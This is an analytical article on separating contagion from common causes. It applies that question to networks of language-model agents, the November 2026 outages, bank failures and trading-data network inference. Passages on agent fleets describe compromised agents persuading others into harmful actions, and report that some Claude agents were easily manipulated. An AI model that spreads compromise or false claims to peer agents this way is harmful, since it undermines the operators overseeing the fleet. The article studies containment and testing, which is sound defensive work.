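The table assumes that all agents have the same number of neighbours, but letting the number vary doesn't solve the problem in the last row. The spectral radius of an undirected network is at least as large as the smallest number of neighbours any agent has. If every agent has at least 16, R is at least 2/3 × 0.12 × 16 = 1.28, so the group can't be both accurate enough and safe from growing errors.

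This conflict depends on treating true answers and false claims differently. Each agent weighs 17 opinions and follows the majority when accuracy is calculated, but in the contagion calculation a single exposure to a false claim can convince it, whatever its other neighbours say. If the agent applied the majority rule to the false claim too, it would behave like a node in Watts's model with a threshold of about one half, and having more neighbours would protect it from a single mistaken one. The conflict is therefore realistic only for claims that an agent accepts without comparing sources, such as some background facts.

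Under a fixed budget, extra links don't raise R, which seems to remove the conflict, but the accuracy calculation still assumes that every neighbour's answer arrives. If senders' budgets are too small to reach all their neighbours, agents will have fewer than 17 opinions to count. The calculation also assumes that agents err independently, but agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If all 32 always gave the same answer, a vote would be right 65 percent of the time regardless of the number of links.

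Niu and colleagues also ran 21,000 simulations of the spreading process, 500 for each combination of settings, and counted a cascade when at least seven of the 32 agents became spreaders. With fixed exposure per link and q = 1/3, increasing the number of neighbours from 16 to 30 raised R from 0.64 to 1.2 and the frequency of cascades from 4.6 to 19.6 percent. Cascades therefore occurred even when R was below 1.

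With a fixed budget and q = 2/3, R was 1.2 for every number of neighbours, but the frequency of cascades still ranged from 16 to 28 percent. R describes the start of a cascade, when almost every exposure reaches an agent that hasn't seen the claim. Later, a spreading agent wastes some of its budget on neighbours that have already adopted or rejected the claim, and how much it wastes depends on the topology.

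### The six-agent experiment

Niu and colleagues then tested their predictions with six copies of the language model grok-4.3. They wrote 36 fictional tasks with two possible answers each and gave one copy a false answer to pass on. In all 36 tasks, they measured how many neighbours adopted it directly, and they continued 12 of the tasks until the false answer stopped spreading.

| Neighbours per agent | Average number of agents that adopted it directly | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it | Share of the other five agents that adopted it by the end (12 tasks) |
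|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | one third | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | one third | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | one third | 33% |

Direct spread rose in proportion to the number of neighbours, as the model predicts for fixed exposure per link, but the design almost guaranteed this result. Each agent had its own source for the correct answer, with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, while the false report was rated 0.80. In all 420 decisions, agents followed the stated ratings. The two with sources rated 0.74 and 0.78 adopted the false answer, the one whose source tied at 0.80 said it was unsure, and the other three kept the correct answer. Since the tasks rotated these ratings evenly among the positions, exactly a third of exposed neighbours had to adopt the false answer on every topology.

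Niu and colleagues call the experiment a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how easily false claims spread in practice. The experiment also shows why a reproduction number above 1 means little in a very small group. When every agent was linked to all the others, the first agent convinced 1.667 others on average, but the cascade always ended there because no other agent would adopt the answer.

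### A measured influence matrix

These models assume that all links are equally strong or that the number of links determines their strength. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) instead tried to measure how much each agent influenced each of the others. The agents in this experiment spread preferences for ways of answering questions, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence, rather than false claims.

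Three agents ran on the same DeepSeek model with different instructions for judging answers. Agent A was told to prefer structured answers, B had neutral instructions, and C was told to prefer evidence. Each agent could choose among five answering methods, each with a weight. For every ordered pair of agents, one judged two of the other's answers in each of 20 rounds. The winning method's weight rose by 8 percent and the losing method's fell by 4 percent. Liu defined influence as the overall change in the weights relative to their original size.

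| | Influence on A | Influence on B | Influence on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A as judge** | – | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| **B as judge** | 0.21 | – | 0.21 |
| **C as judge** | 0.18 | 0.30 | – |

The values are averages over two or four runs (the paper gives both numbers). The spectral radius of this matrix is about 0.4, which suggests that influence dies out. But Liu put a 1 in each empty cell to represent an agent's influence on itself, which raises the spectral radius to about 1.4, and interpreted the result as a cascade. This is the same as setting δ to 0 in Xie and colleagues' equation. If agents never lose a preference, even a very weak influence that goes round a cycle will make the preference grow. Liu acknowledges that the threshold condition is then nearly true by definition and recommends leaving out the 1s in future work. Deciding between the two readings would require knowing how quickly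 preferences fade, which the experiment did not measure.

More fundamentally, the numbers may not reflect influence at all. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the weights changed by 0.169 on average, compared with 0.149 when GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude judged one another. With only DeepSeek agents, the change was 0.134 for coin flips and 0.202 for real judges, but with six pairs in each group, this difference could also be due to chance. The update rule changes the weights no matter who wins, so much of what looks like influence may be random drift.

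Liu also let all three agents judge one another at once and found that the variety of methods fell by 0.9 to 1.6 percent in a single run. But the weights started out equal, which gives the greatest possible variety, so any drift would have reduced it. The coin-flip control is still useful, because an analyst measuring influence between agents can repeat the procedure with random messages and trust only the part of the effect that exceeds this baseline.

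### Ordinary errors and larger groups

A planted codeword or a fixed reliability score makes an error easy to follow, but errors that models make by themselves may spread differently. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents answered 1,317 questions from two public test sets over five rounds and read one another's answers. Of their claims, 11.8 percent were false or unsupported. The estimated reproduction number was 1.08 on average and 1.21 in networks with a few well-connected hubs. With a defence that checked claims against outside sources, gave less weight to unreliable agents and isolated the worst of them, the average reproduction number fell to 0.81 and the share of false or unsupported claims fell to 7.2 percent.

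By comparison, the fitted values for the codeword in a five-agent mesh give a reproduction number of 0.37 × 4/0.025, or about 59. The two studies define the number differently, so the values aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that results for a harmless codeword greatly overstate how persistently an ordinary error spreads. The estimate of 1.08 is also too close to 1 to help much in predicting the outcome in a group of six, where an error has few agents left to reach after a round or two.

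Making agents harder to convince can also stop them from accepting true claims, an effect these reproduction numbers leave out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with groups of the company's Claude agents, including one experiment in which each agent received different information. According to a Chinese-language account by 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, even the best groups chose the right option only about 85 percent of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the information. More sceptical agents suppressed correct objections, while more open ones were easier to manipulate. Lowering β for false claims is therefore an improvement only if true claims can still spread.

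Real teams can also be far larger than the three to six agents in these experiments. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If every agent read everything the others wrote, the spectral radius would be 999, and with δ at 0.025 an error would spread even if only one in 30,000 attempts to pass it on succeeded. In practice, an agent reads only the entries it looks up, so an error's reach depends on how many agents read the entry that contains it.

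Whether an error spreads also depends on the kind of claim. A computer checks every step of a formal proof, so a false step should fail before other agents can rely on it. A note that an approach is hopeless gets no such check, so a mistaken one could turn hundreds of agents away from a good idea.

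## Telling contagion from a common cause

When every agent in a group gives the same wrong answer, the error may have spread by contagion, with one agent convincing the others. It may instead have a common cause that has nothing to do with the links between the agents, such as a shared model that makes this mistake unprompted.

Suppose A fails and B fails soon afterwards. B failed through contagion if it would have survived without the link from A to B, with everything else, including A's failure, unchanged. B failed from a common cause if the shock or defect that brought down A also reached B directly, so that removing the link would not have saved it. When two funds that hold the same asset fail one after the other, the second failed through contagion if the first fund's sales caused its loss, and from a common cause if bad news about the asset did.

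Contagion and a common cause can also contribute to the same failure. Suppose B stops working when its delays reach 10 seconds. A fault in a shared network adds 6 seconds, and A's failure adds another 6 through the link between A and B. Either removing the link or repairing the network would prevent B's failure. If the network fault adds 12 seconds instead, removing the link would not prevent B's failure, even though A's failure still adds to the delay.

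### Why the records look alike

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the difficulty the reflection problem. A person and a mirror image move together, and an observer who knows nothing about mirrors cannot tell which one causes the other to move. Nagaraj and Lee adapt his equation to AI agents. In its simplest form, the harm that agent k does is

Lₖ = J + λL̄ + ξₖ.

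J is a shock that hits all agents, L̄ is the average harm done by the other agents, and ξₖ is agent k's own bad luck. The parameter λ (0 ≤ λ < 1) is the share of its peers' average harm that an agent passes into its own behaviour. In a large group whose bad luck averages out to zero, the average harm is J/(1 − λ).

A shock of 10 with λ = 0 therefore gives an average harm of 10, and so does a shock of 5 with λ = 0.5. In both cases each agent's harm is 10 plus its own bad luck, so a longer record of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Cutting all the links would, because the average would stay at 10 in the group with λ = 0 and drop to 5 in the other.

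The order of failures is not enough to tell contagion from a common cause if similar actors tend to form links and nobody has recorded what makes them similar, even though A can only infect B by failing first. Shalizi and Thomas (2011) showed this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*.

Suppose half of all programs use a flawed software library. In any month, 30 percent of the programs that use it fail, compared with 2 percent of the others, and no program affects another. Nine in ten links join two programs that use the library or two that don't. A program whose neighbour failed last month then has a 26 percent chance of failing this month, compared with 14 percent if the neighbour kept working. The difference looks like contagion delayed by a month, but it arises only because a program whose neighbour failed is more likely to use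 the library. An analyst can remove the difference by comparing only programs that use the library, but this requires knowing which ones do. The same problem arises when a hidden driver moves several price series.

### Four outages in six days

In November 2026, four large US systems failed within a week, and many people suspected a link.

| System | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Outlook and Teams | 12–13 November | A defect from July, exposed by high load and reduced capacity |
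| Air traffic control | 13 November | A flood of network traffic; a new router is under investigation |
| Chase, a bank | 16 November | An internal software bug |
| Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store | 17 November | A faulty internal update |

Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints about outages, received 6.4 million US reports in seven days, four times its usual number. But in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), the site's research director says the timing looked like a coincidence. Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio saying the government had "zero evidence" of a connection. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the same but then passed on an unnamed technologist's suspicion that AI was responsible. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything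 Seems to Be Crashing*, Adam Segal concludes from the public evidence that the failures had different technical causes.

A shared pressure could still have made all of the outages more likely. Researchers using AI had found serious flaws in widely used software, including the programming languages PHP and Java, and organisations were hurrying to install fixes, which can themselves break things. Senator Mark Warner blamed this rush to patch. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that federal officials and other lawmakers also thought it a likely contributor. It would be a loose kind of common cause, raising the rate of failures at many organisations without causing them all to fail at the same moment.

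Whether the cluster needs any explanation depends on how often chance would produce one. Downdetector counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. It typically sees five in 30 days, according to Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, which is about 1.17 a week. If outages are independent and their average rate μ is constant, the chance of at least four in a week is

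1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6).

If large outages average μ = 1.17 a week, the chance of four or more in a given week is about 3 percent, so such a week should come once or twice a year. An analyst who also counts smaller failures, such as a brief disruption at United Airlines that Monday, might assume an average of two a week. A week with five or more would then occur about 5 percent of the time, or two or three times a year. People also notice a cluster whichever day it starts. If the seven days can begin at any moment, the count of large outages reaches four about five times a year.

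The cluster is therefore compatible with both chance and a shared pressure. If patching had doubled the rate of outages, exactly four in a week would be about five times as likely as at the normal rate. The weeks before the cluster are better evidence. Walker reports three major outages in the 30 days to 16 November, and Microsoft and Chase account for two of them, so at most one occurred in the first 23 days. That period includes the second half of what security specialists called "Black October" because of all the flaws disclosed. The chance of so few outages is about 10 percent at the normal rate and 0.4 percent at double the rate. The patching theory remains plausible only if the fixes took several weeks to cause trouble.

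The known causes don't support the theory well either. Microsoft's defect dates from July. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the defect existed only in a configuration used by the company's email service, not in standard Windows, so it could not have disabled anyone else's computers. Officials traced the air traffic failure to the replacement of old copper wiring. Hurried patching remains possible at Chase and Apple, whose brief explanations neither confirm it nor rule it out.

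### Both mechanisms inside one outage

Four separate causes don't rule out contagion within each outage. The Chase bug delayed transactions involving other banks, and some Wells Fargo customers could not get to their money.

Microsoft's outage combined contagion with a common cause. All the gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to the email service, had the same defect. It made processes inside a busy server wait for one another until the server stopped responding. Load tests had missed the defect because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem is milder (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

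On 12 November, nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service. If the remaining servers shared the traffic evenly, each had to carry about 16 percent more. Traffic from Teams then moved to the same gateway, and North American use reached its daily peak. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the next healthy one, which hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding.

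According to Microsoft, the service could have handled this load if it had not had the defect. If traffic had not been rerouted automatically, the first failures would not have added load to the other servers, and many of those servers would probably have kept working. It is unclear how many, because some may have been close to failing under their own load. The links also slowed the recovery. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) quotes a Microsoft executive explaining that waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back.

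### How likely is contagion between banks?

In *How Likely Is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young (2015) argue that contagion between banks is often less likely than separate direct shocks to the same banks. Their argument depends on four premises.

- A loss first uses up the bank's own net worth. A bank with a net worth of 5 that loses 30 leaves its creditors 25 short.
- Other banks bear only part of the shortfall. If they hold a fifth of the failed bank's debt, they lose 5, and depositors and other outside creditors lose 20.
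- Losses do not grow as they move from bank to bank. Banks follow Eisenberg and Noe's payment rule, bankruptcy costs nothing, and creditors write nothing down before a default.
- Direct shocks are independent and follow the same distribution relative to each bank's assets. Very large ones are also rare enough that one loss of at least 30 is no more likely than two separate losses of at least 5 and at least 25.

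In an example with two banks of equal size, each has a net worth of 5. The first bank must lose at least 30 to topple the second through contagion, whereas direct losses of 5 at each bank are enough for both to fail. Applied repeatedly, the last premise implies that a loss of 30 is no more likely than six separate losses of 5, and two such losses are more likely than six. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, both banks fail directly in about 0.7 percent of cases, while the first bank loses at least 30 in about three cases in ten million.

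The gap depends heavily on how rare large losses are. If the chance of losing at least x is instead 1/(1 + x)², a loss of at least 30 has a 0.10 percent chance and two direct failures have a 0.08 percent chance, so contagion is slightly more likely. Dependence between the shocks would make two direct failures more likely, because a common cause makes it easier for both banks to fail directly.

Fire sales and write-downs before default contradict the third premise, because both can add to losses as they spread. Glasserman and Young also list bankruptcy costs and a loss of confidence as ways networks can magnify shocks. Covi and Huser's simulations support both sides, since direct exposures caused very little of the worst losses but fire sales caused about a third. The argument is strong for plain defaults on loans but weak for the other channels.

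The argument is even weaker for language-model agents, because its third premise, which limits how far a bank's losses can reach, has no counterpart for text that anyone can copy. A failed bank's creditors divide the loss among them, whereas every agent that reads a false message receives the whole message.

### Agents built on one model

Nagaraj and Lee model both contagion and a common cause in a fleet of agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that many products depend on. They measure the fleet's risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst few percent of cases.

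In one example, each agent does an average harm of 0.15 by itself, and a shared shock, such as a bad model update, adds 1 to every agent's harm in 3 percent of cases. As the fleet grows, the average of the agents' own harms approaches 0.15 in every case. The worst 5 percent of cases still include every case with the shock, so three-fifths of them have the extra harm. The expected shortfall, which is the average harm per agent in those worst cases, therefore approaches 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, while the average over all cases is 0.18. Without the shared shock, the expected shortfall would approach 0.15.

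In contagion, each compromised agent can compromise the agents linked to it. Segmenting the fleet into groups with no links between them confines an outbreak to the group where it starts.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Illustrative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding agents does not dilute a shared shock | The agents' own harms are independent | Expected shortfall of 0.75, average harm of 0.18 |
| A large outbreak requires a reproduction number above 1 | Random links, each of which transmits independently | At 2, a large outbreak reaches 80% of the fleet |
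| Segmentation divides the size of an outbreak by the number of groups | As above, with one starting point and groups of equal size | With four groups, 20% of the fleet |

The theorems hold in the limit of a very large fleet, and Nagaraj and Lee chose all the numbers for illustration. Their simulations use the same assumptions as the proofs, so the close match between them confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real fleets behave this way. Nagaraj and Lee say the probability of a shared shock is nearly impossible to estimate, since an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide failure or none.

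Cutting links leaves the common exposure in place. A faulty model update would reach all four groups at once, even though an outbreak starting with one agent would stay in one group. To reduce the common exposure, an operator has to limit the share of agents the shock can reach, for example by updating a few agents first or running some on another model. Nagaraj and Lee call this segmentation too. For irreversible harm, they prove that the part of the expected shortfall due to the shared shock falls in proportion to the share of agents exposed.

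Nagaraj and Lee also show how cutting links can fail to contain an outbreak. An agent that cannot break into another may still persuade it to do something harmful. In their example, technical links alone give a reproduction number of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, for a total of 1.2, which allows an outbreak to reach 31 percent of the fleet. If persuasion alone has a reproduction number above 1 and agents in different groups can still message one another, cutting only the technical links between groups no longer caps an outbreak. Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent then spreads the compromise by both routes. Nagaraj and Lee think this is plausible where agents write to shared files, but they have not tested it.

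Running every agent on a different model might not stop their failures from rising and falling together. A theorem shows that this can happen without a shared model if agents defer to one another more under stress, but no experiment has yet tested whether they defer more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 trading experiment by Hansen and Lee, in which language models followed their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for finance professionals. The models were more likely to follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit.

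### Tests that can separate them

Records of failures alone cannot separate contagion from a common cause, so an analyst has to change something or find a case where something changed for an unrelated reason. Removing a link tests for contagion directly. During the air traffic outage, the network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, reports that the system stabilised after the contractor blocked traffic from two sites, one in Arkansas and one in Texas. This is good evidence that the trouble was spreading through the network. But because the contractor blocked both sites, the result doesn't show which one mattered, and without a second network for comparison, nobody could check whether the connection attempts would have subsided by themselves. The aviation agency also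 disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers in case they shared a defect.

Developers of AI agents can test for contagion more directly by giving two copies of a group the same tasks and the same starting error, blocking one link in one copy, and repeating the comparison many times. If the receiving agent makes the mistake equally often in both copies, the link didn't cause it. The blocked messages may also have carried useful information, so a fair test replaces them with harmless messages of similar length or blocks only the false claim.

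Randomised shocks solve the problem that similar actors tend to form links. In the example of the flawed library, an analyst could switch off programs at random. Without contagion, neighbours of those programs would fail in 16 percent of cases, the same as all other programs, because the random choice doesn't depend on which programs use the library. A higher rate among the neighbours would be evidence of contagion. The experiment measures how strongly failures can spread, but it doesn't establish that they spread in a particular past incident.

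Where experiments are impractical, an analyst can look at unconnected companies that use the same model. If their agents start making the same mistake within an hour of a model update, contagion is a poor explanation. Nagaraj and Lee describe a hypothetical fleet of medical assistants that barely interact but would all misjudge patients after a bad update. An analyst can also look at linked agents that use different models, where a shared mistake suggests contagion. Neither comparison is conclusive by itself. Agents that exchange no messages may still share a request quota or a corrupted database, and different models may have learned the same error from similar training data.

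An analyst could test the patching theory of the November outages in the same way, by comparing the number of outages among organisations that installed the October fixes at once with the number among similar, unconnected ones that waited. Outsiders lack the data because companies disclose their outages one at a time, if at all, and, as Gioino notes, no US agency publishes a running count.

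## Inferring who influences whom from trading data

Analysts can rarely block the link between two trading programs to see what changes, and often they don't know whether the link exists. Firms keep their code secret, most exchanges publish orders without names, and programs leave no record of reacting to each other's trades. Analysts therefore have to estimate the network from the timing of orders and price changes, much as engineers infer influence networks for power grids from past outages.

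### What different records contain

| Record | What an analyst can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public prices | When and how far each price moved | Who traded |
| Public order feeds | Every order, cancellation and trade | Who sent each order |
| A broker's records | Each client's trades, under a fixed number | Everything that happens outside the broker |
| Records of exchanges and regulators | The firm or account behind each order | Often the program behind it |
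| Public blockchains | The wallet address behind each order | Who owns the wallet |

Account-level records are the most informative, and investigators used them to study the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief collapse of US share prices. But even in these records, a node seldom represents a single program. *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders* (2026) uses data that identify the trader behind every order and show whether the order was for a client. Client orders made up almost half of the trading volume, so a network based on traders' names alone would mix the activity of a firm's own programs with its clients' decisions.

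Some blockchain exchanges now let outsiders link trades to individual wallets. Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*, analyzed 14.3 million orders for immediate execution from 147,113 wallets on one such exchange and ranked the wallets by how far the price moved after they traded. The rankings for adjacent ten-day periods had a correlation of 0.52. Adding the top wallets' activity to a standard forecast of the price one second ahead raised the share of variation it explained from about 10.9 to 12.3 percent. That gain was 1.6 times the largest gain from any of 200 comparison groups of similarly active wallets. The top wallets' trades therefore help predict the next price move, but their owners may be anticipating the move rather than causing it.

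If orders carry no names, an analyst can group them by how they behave. *ClusterLOB* (2025) does this and finds that trading strategies based on the groups outperform strategies that ignore them. In a network built from such groups, each node is a style of trading, and one program may use several styles.

*Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability* (2026) groups traders' virtual servers by their patterns of orders and trades. The first pass ignored which trading desk each server belonged to, yet only 60 of 2,033 desks had servers in more than one group. Behaviour is therefore a good clue to which servers share a desk, but it is less useful for telling desks apart because those with similar strategies end up in the same group. The study treats 182 such groups as individual participants.

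### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Once an analyst has chosen the nodes, the simplest way to look for edges is to test whether one node's past helps to forecast another's future. Suppose A(t) and B(t) are the net purchases of two programs in second t. The analyst fits the equation

B(t+1) = a + b B(t) + c A(t) + error

with and without A. If A's past improves the forecast by more than chance would, A "Granger-causes" B, a term named after the economist Clive Granger. The analyst then draws an edge from A to B and repeats the test for every ordered pair.

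In *Econometric measures of connectedness and systemic risk*, Billio, Getmansky and colleagues (2012) applied such tests to the monthly returns of hedge funds, banks, brokers and insurers. They found that the four sectors had become highly interrelated over the previous decade and that banks were much more important than the others in transmitting shocks. "Transmitting" overstates this evidence, since an edge means only that one institution's returns helped to forecast another's.

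Monthly returns are also far too infrequent to capture what trading programs do. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (Karpman, Basu and Easley, 2022) uses trades within the day instead. An edge in its networks means that data on trading in one firm's shares help forecast, for example, whether another firm's volatility will rise or fall. The networks were densest in 2007, and Lehman Brothers was already highly connected in 2006. However, the nodes are the firms whose shares are traded, not the programs that trade them.

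The equation above can miss nonlinear influence. Suppose A buys or sells at random, and B repeats its own last trade whenever A buys and reverses it whenever A sells. B then buys after half of A's purchases and half of A's sales, so c is zero even though A completely controls what B does next.

Transfer entropy detects this influence. It measures how much A's latest action, a, reduces the uncertainty about B's next action, b′, for someone who already knows B's latest action, b:

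T = Σ p(b′, b, a) log₂ [p(b′ | b, a) / p(b′ | b)].

The sum covers all combinations of the three actions, and p is how often each combination occurs. In this example, the two possible actions are equally likely for B's next trade if we know only B's past, but adding A's action determines which one B takes. T is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

However, transfer entropy needs much more data. If an analyst considers the last five actions of each program, there are 1,024 possible histories, and each has to occur often enough for the analyst to estimate what follows it.

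Neither measure can rule out a common cause. If both programs trade on the same news feed and A reacts a second sooner, A's trades will predict B's without influencing them.

### Lead-lag networks among a broker's clients

*Statistically validated lead-lag networks and inventory prediction in the foreign exchange market* (Challet, Chicheportiche and colleagues, 2016) uses records of currency trades by clients of the Swiss broker Swissquote and of a large bank. It uses a four-step method to look for groups of traders whose actions regularly came before those of other groups.

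1. Divide the trading day into hours, and label each of the 500 most active traders in each hour as a net buyer, a net seller or neutral.
2. Link two traders if their labels coincide more often than chance would explain, and sort the linked traders into groups.
3. Add up the trades in each group, and label the whole group in the same way.
4. Compare each group's label in one hour with every group's label in the next hour, and draw an edge if a combination occurs too often to be chance.

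For example, suppose one group sells in 200 of 1,000 hours and another buys in 200 of them. If the two groups were unrelated, about 40 of the first group's selling hours would be followed by an hour in which the second group bought. The probability of at least 60 such matches would be about one in 10,000.

The most common edge in the real data ran from a group to itself, so the group's trades in one hour helped predict its trades in the next. Other edges ran between groups. For example, one group of Swissquote clients regularly sold euros for dollars in the hour after another group did. A model that used the groups' recent actions could predict whether Swissquote's clients as a whole would be net buyers or sellers in the next hour, but the same method failed for the bank's clients.

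Challet and colleagues call these networks causal, but they think the edges probably arise because strategies react at different speeds. For example, two programs might average past prices over different periods. The slower program then responds to the price rather than to the faster program, so stopping the faster one would change the slower one's trades only if the faster one's trades had moved the price.

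### A Hawkes model of two algorithms

Hourly slices are too coarse for programs that react within milliseconds. A Hawkes process avoids slices by working with the exact time of each event, such as an order or a price change. Every event temporarily raises the rate of later events. The rate at which actor i acts at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ Σₛ φᵢⱼ(t − s),

where s runs over the times of actor j's past events. The baseline μᵢ is the rate of events that come from outside the model. The kernel φᵢⱼ is the amount by which an event at j raises i's rate after a given delay. The total area under the kernel is the average number of events at i that one event at j directly triggers, and this number is the edge weight from j to i.

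Suppose a fit to the orders of two algorithms, A and B, gives these weights.

| | from A | from B |
|---|---|---|
| **to A** | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **to B** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

An order from B triggers 0.4 orders from A on average and another 0.5 from B itself. Each of those can trigger more.

| | Orders from A | Orders from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Triggered by it directly | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
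| Triggered by those | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Next round | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| All later rounds | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| Sum | 1.48 | 2.59 | 4.07 |

One outside event at B therefore leads to about 4.1 orders in all, including the event itself, while one at A leads to about 2.6. These totals are the column sums of (I − G)⁻¹, where G is the matrix of weights. The spectral radius of G is 0.7, so the activity dies out.

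If outside events reach A and B equally often, 70 percent of all orders are reactions to earlier ones. The share is 61 percent if outside events reach only A and 75 percent if they reach only B. The spectral radius is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the activity the algorithms generate themselves.

In practice the nodes are usually types of order, because public feeds don't identify the algorithms. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), for instance, applies the equation to buy and sell orders of different sizes. *Parametric estimation of Hawkes processes based on ordinary least squares* (2026) interprets three components of a fitted model as three types of trader. In tests on Apple and Meta shares, the components differed in strength on more than 97 percent of trading days. But a single program that reacts in three ways could produce the same pattern.

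Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, says that Hawkes models estimate Granger-type influence, not causal influence. A common cause can therefore produce edges here too. Like Yu and colleagues' weights for AI agents, each weight also depends on how the actor responds to what it sees. A weight of 0.4 from B to A could mean that A sees all of B's orders and reacts to 40 percent of them, or that A sees only 40 percent of them and reacts to all of those.

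### Trading partners in London and Stockholm

When trading data identify each firm, researchers can address the more direct question of who trades with whom. *High-frequency trading and networked markets* (Musciotto, Piilo and Mantegna, 2021) examined the 20 most heavily traded shares on the London Stock Exchange in 2004–2006 and on Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange in 2010–2011 and 2018. The London data identified each member firm by an anonymous code, and the Stockholm data gave names.

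The network links two firms if they traded with each other unusually often or unusually rarely in a given share and month. The test compares how often one firm accepted the other's standing offers to buy or sell with the number expected if every firm made the same total number of trades but with random partners. The table gives the results for three shares with about 100,000 trades a month each. It counts A accepting B's offers and B accepting A's as separate pairs.

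| | BP, London, 2006 | Electrolux, Stockholm, 2011 | SKF, Stockholm, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms trading the share | 203 | 78 | 64 |
| Pairs trading unusually often in at least 6 months | 4 | 70 | 104 |
| Pairs trading unusually rarely in at least 6 months | 13 | 48 | 81 |
| Pairs trading unusually often in all 12 months | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Pairs trading unusually rarely in all 12 months | 1 | 5 | 14 |

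Musciotto and colleagues also used public information to identify which Stockholm firms were mainly high-frequency traders, whose programs can react within microseconds. These firms traded with slower firms more often, and with one another less often, than they would have if paired at random. This held for every share in every month of 2011 and 2018. Musciotto and colleagues conclude that fast firms avoid one another even though the offers are anonymous.

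The shares were chosen to have similar numbers of trades so that the tests would be equally sensitive, but the BP trades were spread over many more firms. Each possible pair of firms in London averaged about 2.5 trades a month, compared with 17 for Electrolux and 25 for SKF, and a preference is easier to detect when a pair trades more. The rise within Stockholm between 2011 and 2018 is therefore better evidence of a real change than the contrast with London.

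Random pairing also doesn't account for the time of day. A firm that trades only in the morning will rarely trade with one that trades only in the afternoon, even if neither is avoiding the other. Trading hours are less likely to explain a low number of trades between fast firms that trade all day.

Unlike an edge in a Hawkes model, an edge here doesn't mean that one firm's orders prompt another's. It still matters for cascades, because if a fast firm withdrew in a crisis, the slower firms that rely on its offers would probably notice first.

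### The dispute over near-critical markets

Researchers have also used Hawkes processes to estimate how much of a whole market's activity is a reaction to its own past. They usually treat every change in the mid-price, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, as the same kind of event. The model then has a single weight, the branching ratio n, which is the reproduction number of price changes. One outside event leads to 1/(1 − n) events on average, or about 3 if n is 0.7 and 100 if n is 0.99. At n = 1 the market is critical, and activity can sustain itself with almost no news.

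Filimonov and Sornette (2012) studied the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on the US stock market. They estimated that outside information caused 70 percent of its price changes in 1998 but less than 30 percent from 2007, so n, the share triggered by earlier price changes, rose from 0.3 to above 0.7. This is consistent with the idea that automated trading made the market react more to its own price changes.

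Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found instead that n had stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. Filimonov and Sornette had used windows of up to 30 minutes and a kernel that fades quickly, which leaves out slow reactions. Hardiman and colleagues used two-month windows and a kernel with a long tail. They also simulated markets in which n was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years. Applied to these simulations, the earlier method gave a value below 1 that rose steadily, much like the original result. In their view, automation had made the market's reactions faster without making them more numerous.

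Long windows have their own problem, which a simple formula from Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, makes clear. If an analyst counts the events in many windows of equal length, then

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

When independent events occur at a constant rate, the variance of their counts equals the mean, so the estimated n is 0. Suppose events never trigger one another, but the market has equal numbers of quiet and busy windows, which average 80 and 120 events respectively. The mean count is 100 and the variance is 100 + 20² = 500, so the estimated n is about 0.55. If the windows and the quiet and busy spells are all ten times as long, the mean is 1,000, the variance is 1,000 + 200² = 41,000, and the estimate rises to 0.84.

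Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, showed that this could explain the result of Hardiman and colleagues. They simulated independent events at the average rate of each real trading day, so the true n was 0. When they fitted these events with a method similar to that of Hardiman and colleagues, they estimated n at around 1 for almost the whole 14 years, and a standard test of the fit did not reveal the error.

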